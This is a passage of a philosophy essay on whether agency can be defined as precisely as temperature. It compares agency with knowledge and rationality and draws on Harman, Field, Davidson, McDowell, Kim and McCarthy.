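Conflicting intuitions only partly explain why knowledge and rationality have resisted definition. They explain the trouble with the barns, where Ernest Sosa accepts that Henry knows and most others deny it, and the discomfort of Allais's choices, where one person can be drawn to both certainty and independence. But the justified-true-belief definition failed because nearly everyone agreed about the ten coins. Philosophers could have kept the definition and overruled that judgement, as physicists overruled the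 feeling that a metal handle is colder than the door. Hetherington (2016) says in *Gettier problem* that some now question whether the usual intuitions about such cases are justified. But physicists had good reason to trust their instruments more than their hands. Philosophers would have a comparable reason to trust the definition over the judgement only if the definition had proved useful in some theory, which it hasn't.

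Other philosophers blame vague or shifting usage. Hannah, who was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, will say she knows it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it. If she has an urgent bill to pay, she may say she doesn't know. Contextualists think "knows" works like "tall", whose standard depends on the conversation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is plausible about Hannah, but it doesn't explain Smith's case, because he doesn't know about the coins by anybody's standards. Vagueness doesn't prevent a definition either. People have replaced "warm" with a temperature, and "tall" is easy to make exact once someone has chosen a height.

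Williamson's explanation, that the concept is basic, fits knowledge best. It doesn't fit rational choice, which has several exact definitions, and people disagree about which is correct. A basic concept can also be exact. Williamson mentions the axiom that sets with the same members are identical, which is precise even though it doesn't define "set".

The concept of knowledge may also seem more flawed than it is because philosophers demanded a definition with no counterexamples. Carnap never demanded that of an explication, and people accept the biologists' concept of a fish even though it leaves out whales. Edward Craig proposed in 1990 that people have the concept of knowledge in order to pick out reliable informants, and he was willing to accept some counterexamples to an account based on that purpose.

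Most of these failures could also occur with a descriptive concept. "Cause" attracts counterexamples, "warm" is vague, "tall" shifts with context and "red" may be too basic to define. Physicists face the grue problem too, since they could invent a quantity that matches temperature until 2050 and differs afterwards, but they have made good thermometers without solving it. It is harder to find a descriptive parallel for the disagreements over Allais's choices and Newcomb's boxes, because both sides can accept all the facts and mathematics and still give different advice.

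### Where agency might belong

These cases suggest several ways to tell whether agency is more like temperature or more like knowledge and rationality. It may be more like temperature in some rows of the table and more like knowledge and rationality in others.

| What to check | Like temperature if | Like knowledge or rationality if |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday judgements | People mostly agree about which things have goals and how strongly they pursue them, as they agree about which bucket is warmer | People agree about easy cases but divide over important ones, as they do over Newcomb's boxes |
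| Clashes between a definition and a judgement | People let the definition correct them, as a thermometer does about the metal handle | People give up the definition, as philosophers did after Gettier |
| Rival exact versions | They agree, or a rule converts one into another, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit | They give incompatible answers, as different values of λ do |
| Applying the definition | An observer can apply it without first deciding whether the thing is an agent | She has to decide that first, as Williamson thinks we must decide whether someone knows |
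| Usefulness | The exact concept appears in many laws, as temperature does | People use the concept mainly to evaluate one another |
| Disputes that remain when the facts are in | They are about where to draw a line or which units to use | They are about what an agent should do or believe |

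## Whether a normative concept can be defined precisely

Philosophers haven't agreed on definitions of knowledge or rationality, but that doesn't show that no normative concept can be defined precisely. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and logic and probability theory are the obvious places to look for one, because people use both to criticize each other's reasoning and both are as exact as anything in mathematics.

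### Valid arguments and coherent degrees of belief

An argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. For simple arguments, a case is a way of making each basic sentence true or false. Suppose someone looking for Ann believes that she is in the museum or at the concert, and then learns that she isn't in the museum. There are four cases, because "Ann is in the museum" and "Ann is at the concert" may each be true or false. Both premises are true only in the case where she is at the concert but not in the museum, so it follows that she is at the concert. Logicians have extended the definition to sentences containing "all" and "some" without making it less exact.

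Validity also seems to govern how people ought to think. Someone who accepted both premises but denied that Ann was at the concert would be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Frege classed logic with ethics as a "normative science" whose laws prescribe how everyone should think.

The second candidate is coherence among degrees of belief, which means they obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't is incoherent, because the two figures must add up to 100%. Many philosophers hold that an ideally rational person would be coherent in this sense.

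### Harman's objection

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people confuse logic with a theory of reasoning. In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), he pointed out that a principle of logic concerns what follows from what and doesn't mention belief. Suppose a woman believes that her train leaves at nine, and that if it leaves at nine, it will be on the departure board. It follows that the train is on the board. But if she looks at the board and the train isn't there, she shouldn't conclude that it's there. She should give up one of the beliefs she started with, and logic doesn't determine which one.

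A rule that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs has other faults:

- It would fill their heads with rubbish. If a man believes that he is wearing blue socks, it follows that he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. Harman thought it would be irrational to spend a finite memory on such things.
- It would demand the impossible. A surprising theorem may follow from the axioms of arithmetic even though its shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.
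- It would approve of any belief somebody already had. John Broome noticed that every belief follows from itself, so a man who believed something for no reason would be obliged to go on believing it.

Even the rule against inconsistency has exceptions. A historian who has checked every claim in her book has good reason to believe each of them. She also has good reason to believe the book contains at least one mistake, since long books nearly always do. These beliefs can't all be true, but it would be unreasonable to give up any of them.

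Harman added that when inconsistency is a fault, the fault may have nothing special to do with logic. People also shouldn't keep believing what they know chemistry or geology rules out, and no one concludes from this that "granite" is a normative concept. He still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role in reasoning, but admitted he couldn't say what it was.

If Harman is right, validity is a descriptive concept that people happen to find useful when they reason, and the norm must come from a further principle linking validity to what people ought to believe. John MacFarlane calls these bridge principles. He distinguishes eighteen of them by whether they state an obligation, a permission or merely a reason, whether they concern believing the conclusion or not disbelieving it, and how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. On one of the better ones, a person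 ought not to believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. The woman at the station can comply by giving up a premise, but the historian still can't comply without giving up a reasonable belief.

Harman's own principle, in *Change in View* (1986), is much weaker. It states that when things a person believes immediately imply something, this "can be a reason" to believe it. That is hard to dispute, but also far from exact. Hartry Field proposed a principle that is exact and also deals with the historian. If premises A₁ to Aₙ together imply a conclusion C, a person's degrees of belief, cr, ought to satisfy:

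cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1)

Suppose the historian is 99% sure of each claim in her book. If the book makes ten claims, she ought to be at least 90% sure that all ten are true. This minimum falls to 50% for fifty claims and to zero for a hundred. So she can be nearly certain of every claim and still believe that the book contains a mistake.

Harman would object that people can rarely reason with probabilities, because the memory and computation required grow exponentially. But a standard can be precise even if it is too demanding for anyone to follow. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2019) argues that both sides of the debate over whether logic is normative confuse different kinds of normative assessment. A principle might direct a person's reasoning, provide a standard for evaluating her beliefs, or justify praising or blaming her. Harman's objections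 are strong against treating logic as a set of directions, but weaker against the claim that a person whose beliefs contradict one another falls short of an ideal.

Niko Kolodny goes further than Harman and doubts that coherence matters in itself. If someone believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't, at least one of those beliefs must lack good evidence, and Kolodny thinks that is the only thing wrong. If so, "coherent" is a descriptive word, like "valid".

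These objections leave Field's principle as the best example, since it contains an "ought" and nothing vague. But it is an exact norm, not quite an exact definition of a normative concept, because it uses "ought" without defining it. This needn't be a problem for defining agency. If being an agent means largely complying with certain norms, the definition has to state those norms but doesn't have to explain what makes them binding.

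### Exact concepts that resist reduction

Jackman uses chess to illustrate how one vocabulary can fail to translate into another. A piece is a rook because of how it moves, so the rules of chess define "rook" perfectly. No description of shape or material does, because even if every rook anyone had ever seen were a small wooden tower, somebody could use a bottle top instead.

Tarski's definition of truth has the same combination of features. Take a tiny language with two basic sentences, "Snow is white" and "Grass is red", and the words "not" and "and". Someone can define truth for it in English as follows:

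1. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
2. "Grass is red" is true if and only if grass is red.
3. A sentence that begins with "not" is true if and only if the rest of it isn't true.
4. Two sentences joined by "and" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

These four rules cover infinitely many sentences. They mention snow and grass as well as words, so they aren't rules about spelling alone. In a language this small, someone could still write a spelling rule that picks out the true sentences, by noting that the first basic sentence is true and the second false. In the stronger languages that Tarski's proof covers, no such rule exists.

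Davidson thought the mind might be more like the small language. A long enough physical description might happen to fit every event of a given mental kind, but the match still wouldn't be a law. He explained this with a variation on Goodman's "grue". An "emerire" is an emerald examined before a certain date, or a sapphire not examined before then. "All emeralds are grue" is a bad generalization, but "All emerires are grue" follows from two good ones, that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue. Davidson concluded that "grue" suits some words and not others, rather than being defective in itself. He thought that mental and physical words don't suit each other either.

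"Grue" and "emerire" are as exact as "green" and "emerald", so vagueness isn't what prevents words from fitting together in laws. Davidson could therefore be right that no strict laws link beliefs to brain states, and someone could still define belief, or agency, exactly in other terms. An argument that agency can't be defined has to show that the norm itself can't be stated.

### McDowell on rules and their limits

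McDowell came closest to arguing this. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he described a kind person as someone who can reliably tell what a situation requires, though she may have no better description of it than "the thing to do". She can't simply avoid upsetting people, because she has to recognize when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. McDowell thought it implausible that anyone could turn this ability into a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, cases would arise in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even to the person who wrote them.

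McDowell blamed resistance to this idea on the assumption that anybody who acts consistently must be following a formula. To challenge this assumption, he borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Neither the numbers he had already written nor his saying "I'm adding 2 each time" ruled this out. McDowell concluded that when we credit someone with understanding a rule, we aren't inferring that a mechanism inside him will produce the right answers for ever.

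This removes one reason for thinking that there must be a formula for kindness, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Wittgenstein's example uses the rule "add 2", which is about as exact as a rule can be, so if the example counted against exact definitions, it would count against that rule too.

In a 1985 paper on Davidson, McDowell extended the claim from morality to rationality. An observer who thinks it is always irrational to turn down money might see a man refuse an insultingly small share of a prize, and gradually come to think he had a good reason. She has made sense of him by correcting her idea of what is reasonable. McDowell argued that because nobody can foresee all such corrections, no permanent list of principles could capture rationality, and no strict laws about the mind could be based on such a list.

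The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* raises several objections:

- Usually an observer who comes to understand somebody has just learned more about him. She may find out, for example, that the man had quarrelled with the person offering the money. Davidson's own reason for keeping interpretations open was that new evidence keeps arriving, and he didn't mention changing standards.
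- McDowell's ideal may go beyond anything the agent accepts, whereas Davidson was concerned with standards to which the agent is already committed. It is hard to see how an ideal that nobody yet grasps could be a condition for having beliefs now.
- Even if no strict rule settles what people ought to do, a strict law might still settle what they will do. For example, no rule may determine how long a jury ought to deliberate, while a psychologist predicts to the minute when a tired one will give up.

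The last objection is decisive against the step from uncodifiable norms to the absence of laws, but not against the claim that the norms are uncodifiable, which is what matters for a definition. However, a definition can be exact and still open to correction. Thomson defined temperature exactly in 1848 and replaced that definition with a different exact one in 1854. McDowell could answer that Thomson was free to choose a useful definition, whereas there is a truth about what is reasonable, which a definition could get wrong. Every definition of rationality would then be fallible, as most scientific theories are, but people could still write one down and find out where it goes wrong.

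Brink (2012), in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*, finds a related idea in Davidson. On her reading, a normative explanation always has exceptions that nobody could list in full in any vocabulary. If someone could list them all, the generalization would be descriptive rather than normative. Applied to all norms, this idea would make the third step of the argument true almost by definition. But Field's principle is a counterexample, because it states what degrees of belief ought to be like and has no exceptions.

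### Kim on necessary and contingent connections

Kim also traced the problem to norms, but in a way that depends on their being exact. His argument concerns bridging laws, strict laws that would pair each mental state with a physical one. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. Call this combination M₁, and her belief that the match is off M₂. The argument runs:

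1. M₁ → M₂. Anyone in the first state is also in the second. Kim took the most basic connections of this kind to hold in every possible world, because we can't make sense of someone who has the first two beliefs and lacks the third.
2. M₁ ↔ P₁ and M₂ ↔ P₂. These are the bridging laws, which pair the beliefs with brain states.
3. P₁ → P₂. This follows if we replace each mental state with its physical partner.

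Suppose bridging laws linked beliefs to brain states. We could then use them to derive a law about brains from a necessary truth about reasoning. Physical laws could have been different, but a law derived this way seems to become necessary. Conversely, if the law about brains explains the connection between the beliefs, that connection seems to become contingent. Kim concluded that connections between beliefs can stay necessary, and physical laws contingent, only if there are no bridging laws.

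Davidson couldn't accept the first line as it stands, because he denied that there are strict laws about thoughts or strict laws linking them to brains. So the problem could lie in the first line and not in the bridging laws. Kim might reply that his principle is normative and so isn't the kind of law Davidson denied. But a purely normative principle doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help an interpreter, because the derivation depends on what the woman actually believes.

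The replacement in the third line is also doubtful. Necessarily, every bachelor is unmarried. If a law of nature made all and only the bachelors in some country wear hats, everyone there in a hat would be unmarried. It wouldn't follow that people in hats are unmarried in every possible world, because the law of nature is different in some worlds. Whether Kim's argument involves the same mistake depends on what kind of necessity the bridging laws have, which is disputed.

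*Mental Anomalism* explores a repair on which the first line has exceptions but is still necessary. In every possible world, people who have the first two beliefs generally have the third. Steven Yalowitz objected that once exceptions are allowed, no troubling necessity carries over from minds to brains. The reply is that a principle can have exceptions and still be necessary. Given the bridging laws, the first brain state would generally be accompanied by the second in every possible world, and that still seems too strong for a physical law. The repaired argument survives this objection, though the doubt about replacement remains.

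Kim argued against laws that connect two vocabularies, so even if his argument succeeded, it wouldn't rule out precise definitions. In its original form, the argument also requires at least some principles of rationality to be strict and fully explicit, and McDowell thought there could be no such principles. Someone who wants to show that agency can't be made precise therefore can't rely on both Kim and McDowell.

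### Principles that conflict

A third argument starts from the number of things rationality requires. Davidson's examples include reasoning by the rules of logic, accepting the hypothesis that all one's evidence best supports, changing as few beliefs as possible when something unexpected turns up, and acting on the judgement that takes every relevant consideration into account. Nobody has time to do all of this. A doctor with fifteen minutes to decide whether to operate can check her reasoning, order another test or think again about what the patient would want, but she can't do all three properly.

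The principles may have no fixed order of importance, in which case she can't resolve a conflict by following the most important one. Each principle then holds only when other things are equal, and no list of principles settles what it is rational to do in every situation. Davidson doubted that anyone could list all the principles, but his work on a unified theory of thought and action suggests that at an ideal level they never conflict.

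Some philosophers think that breaking one of these principles can be sensible. Marcia Baron argued that self-deception is sometimes harmless and useful, as when a slightly flattering memory helps a man live with a failure he can no longer put right. Alison McIntyre argued that acting against one's considered judgement can be more rational than following it. For example, a woman may decide to accept a job after weighing everything she can think of, and then find herself turning it down. If she overlooked how much she dreaded the work, refusing may be wiser than accepting.

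William Child had suggested something simpler, that explanations of action depend on too many details of the situation to yield strict laws. The encyclopedia's objection is that striking a match also produces a flame only under a great many conditions, and nobody thinks this puts it outside physics. The argument from conflict avoids this objection because it gives a reason why the list of conditions could never be complete.

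This argument threatens exactness more directly than McDowell's or Kim's. Still, an exact theory can describe an absence of ranking. Height and weight are exact, though there is no single correct way to combine them into a person's "size". We can call one man bigger than another only if he is both taller and heavier, which leaves some pairs unranked. Similarly, an exact theory could call one creature more rational than another if the first did at least as well by every principle and better by at least one, and leave the remaining pairs unranked.

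A definition that requires an agent to be *largely* rational needs more than that. Suppose one creature often contradicts itself but weighs evidence carefully, and another is perfectly consistent but ignores most of what it sees. To decide whether either is rational enough to be an agent, someone has to weigh one kind of failure against the other, and without a ranking any choice of weights looks arbitrary. A definition based on minimal rationality avoids this problem because it can require everything on a short list, such as Loar's fifteen constraints. So the conflict between principles makes agency hard to define only to the extent that agency requires more than minimal rationality.

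### Whether norms are to blame

The mind might be irreducible to the physical for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Montminy (2009), in *Holisme, référence et irréductibilité du mental*, develops an argument that Davidson only hinted at, that holism is enough to rule out reduction. Because a belief depends on its place among many others, an interpreter can't match it to a brain state in isolation from them. She also has to balance considerations such as agreement and simplicity, with no fixed rule for weighing them. On this view, holism and this flexibility in interpretation prevent mental descriptions from being reduced to physical ones.

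One objection is that the way people apply a word doesn't settle what it refers to. People recognized water by its look and taste for thousands of years before chemists found that it was H₂O. Montminy answers objections like this with a theory of how ordinary criteria are connected to reference. Roughly, even the discovery about water relied on people already understanding that "water" applies to whatever stuff fills the lakes and rivers. The holist can argue that the ordinary understanding of "belief" doesn't similarly tie the word to a hidden physical state.

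Davidson later denied that holism was enough, since measurement in physics is holistic too. The argument must therefore rest mainly on flexibility, which isn't peculiar to norms either. Biologists who divide animals into species weigh appearance, ancestry and interbreeding, and sometimes disagree about how much each should count, but they don't suppose that an animal ought to belong to a particular species. If flexibility is what separates mind from brain, agency is not hard to define precisely because it is normative, but because its criteria can be weighed in different ways.

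### Defining agency relative to a standard

We can define agency exactly by first choosing a standard. Let N be a set of exact conditions, such as Loar's constraints or the axioms of expected utility, together with a rule for how many failures to allow. Something is an agent relative to N if its states and behaviour meet the conditions with no more failures than the rule allows. This is a norm-relative description, like "illegal in France".

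The drawback is that the choice of N remains open. Logic has a close parallel. Classical logicians accept the step from "It is not the case that A is false" to A. Intuitionists, who think a mathematical statement is true only if someone could construct a proof of it, reject that step as a general rule. Each side can define "valid" exactly for its own system. But Field points out that these definitions would leave the two sides with nothing to disagree about, because intuitionists do not deny that the step is valid in classical logic. They disagree about which arguments should guide people's beliefs, and that is not part of either definition. Field treats validity as a basic notion and clarifies it by describing how it constrains belief.

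Precise definitions might not settle a dispute about agency. Suppose two people disagree about whether an octopus is an agent, and someone offers them one definition on which it is and another on which it isn't. They may agree on what each definition implies but still disagree about which one is right.

Some standards of rationality are better than others for ascribing goals, depending on the purpose. A fisherman who wants to know what an octopus will do next can try several standards and keep whichever predicts best, which makes his choice as empirical as Regnault's choice of air over mercury for thermometers. The choice of a logic also depends on its use, and engineers use a different one for electrical circuits than linguists use for the structure of phrases. But prediction can't settle whether the octopus deserves to be treated as a creature with aims of its own, and the choice of standard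 for that question may be a moral one.

The choice of standard often makes no difference. For example, a creature that satisfied evidential decision theory in everyday life would nearly always satisfy causal decision theory too. An observer can call something an agent without qualification if it meets every seriously defended standard, and otherwise report which standards it meets. This gives exact answers in most cases and shows where disagreement remains. Someone has to decide which standards are serious, but physicists had to make a similar judgment when they decided which thermometers were worth comparing.

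### McCarthy on approximate theories

John McCarthy rejected the demand for a definition that covers every case. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complained that belief and similar concepts suffer "unjustified destruction by Socratic inquisition". The inquisitor demands a concept precise enough to tell, in any state of the world, whether a sentence that uses it is true. McCarthy thought that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. Beyond the limits of such a theory, people have to improvise, because their common understanding of the concept doesn't determine how to extend it. Sometimes there is no good way to extend it, and some people then wrongly conclude that it was meaningless from the start.

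A thermostat shows how this might work. Someone could write a small theory on which it has just two beliefs, that the room is too cold and that the room is too warm. It has the first when its metal strip closes the switch and the second when the strip opens it, and it always acts to correct whichever problem it believes there is. The theory defines "believes" exactly. If somebody holds a lamp to the strip, the thermostat wrongly believes that the room is too warm. The theory provides no way to tell whether the thermostat also believes that there is a lamp beside it, and it doesn't need one.

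McCarthy also thought that Dennett required too much before ascribing any attitudes. He suspected that it could be reasonable to ascribe beliefs to something without ascribing goals to it, and that much more partial ascriptions made sense. He compared Dennett's strict criteria to starting the number system at 2 in order to persuade sceptics that numbers are useful. In this comparison, the thermostat is the number 1, which isn't interesting by itself, though arithmetic would be awkward without it. He added that people can often most easily express what they know about a thermostat in terms of what it believes and wants, even if the person who repairs it thinks about switches.

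The example of temperature supports his view more than he said. In its ordinary thermodynamic sense, temperature applies to things that have settled into a roughly steady state. A single molecule of tea has no temperature, and a cup of tea may have no single temperature immediately after someone pours in cold milk. Nobody regards this as a failure to define temperature. If an exact concept can have limits, a definition of agency doesn't fail merely because it gives no answer about a man with a strange delusion.

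Physicists can usually tell when the concept of temperature stops applying, because thermodynamics itself specifies the conditions under which it applies. McCarthy didn't offer a comparable test for belief. Without one, anyone whose definition gives the wrong answer can claim that the case lies outside the theory behind it, much as Davidson could say of any sufficiently confused patient that it is no longer clear what the patient believes. The approach also helps least in the cases where people most want a definition. Hardly anyone needs one to decide whether a chess player is trying to win, but people do want one for octopuses, infants and unfamiliar machines. For these, McCarthy's answer may be that the concept doesn't settle the question and people will have to decide how to extend it.
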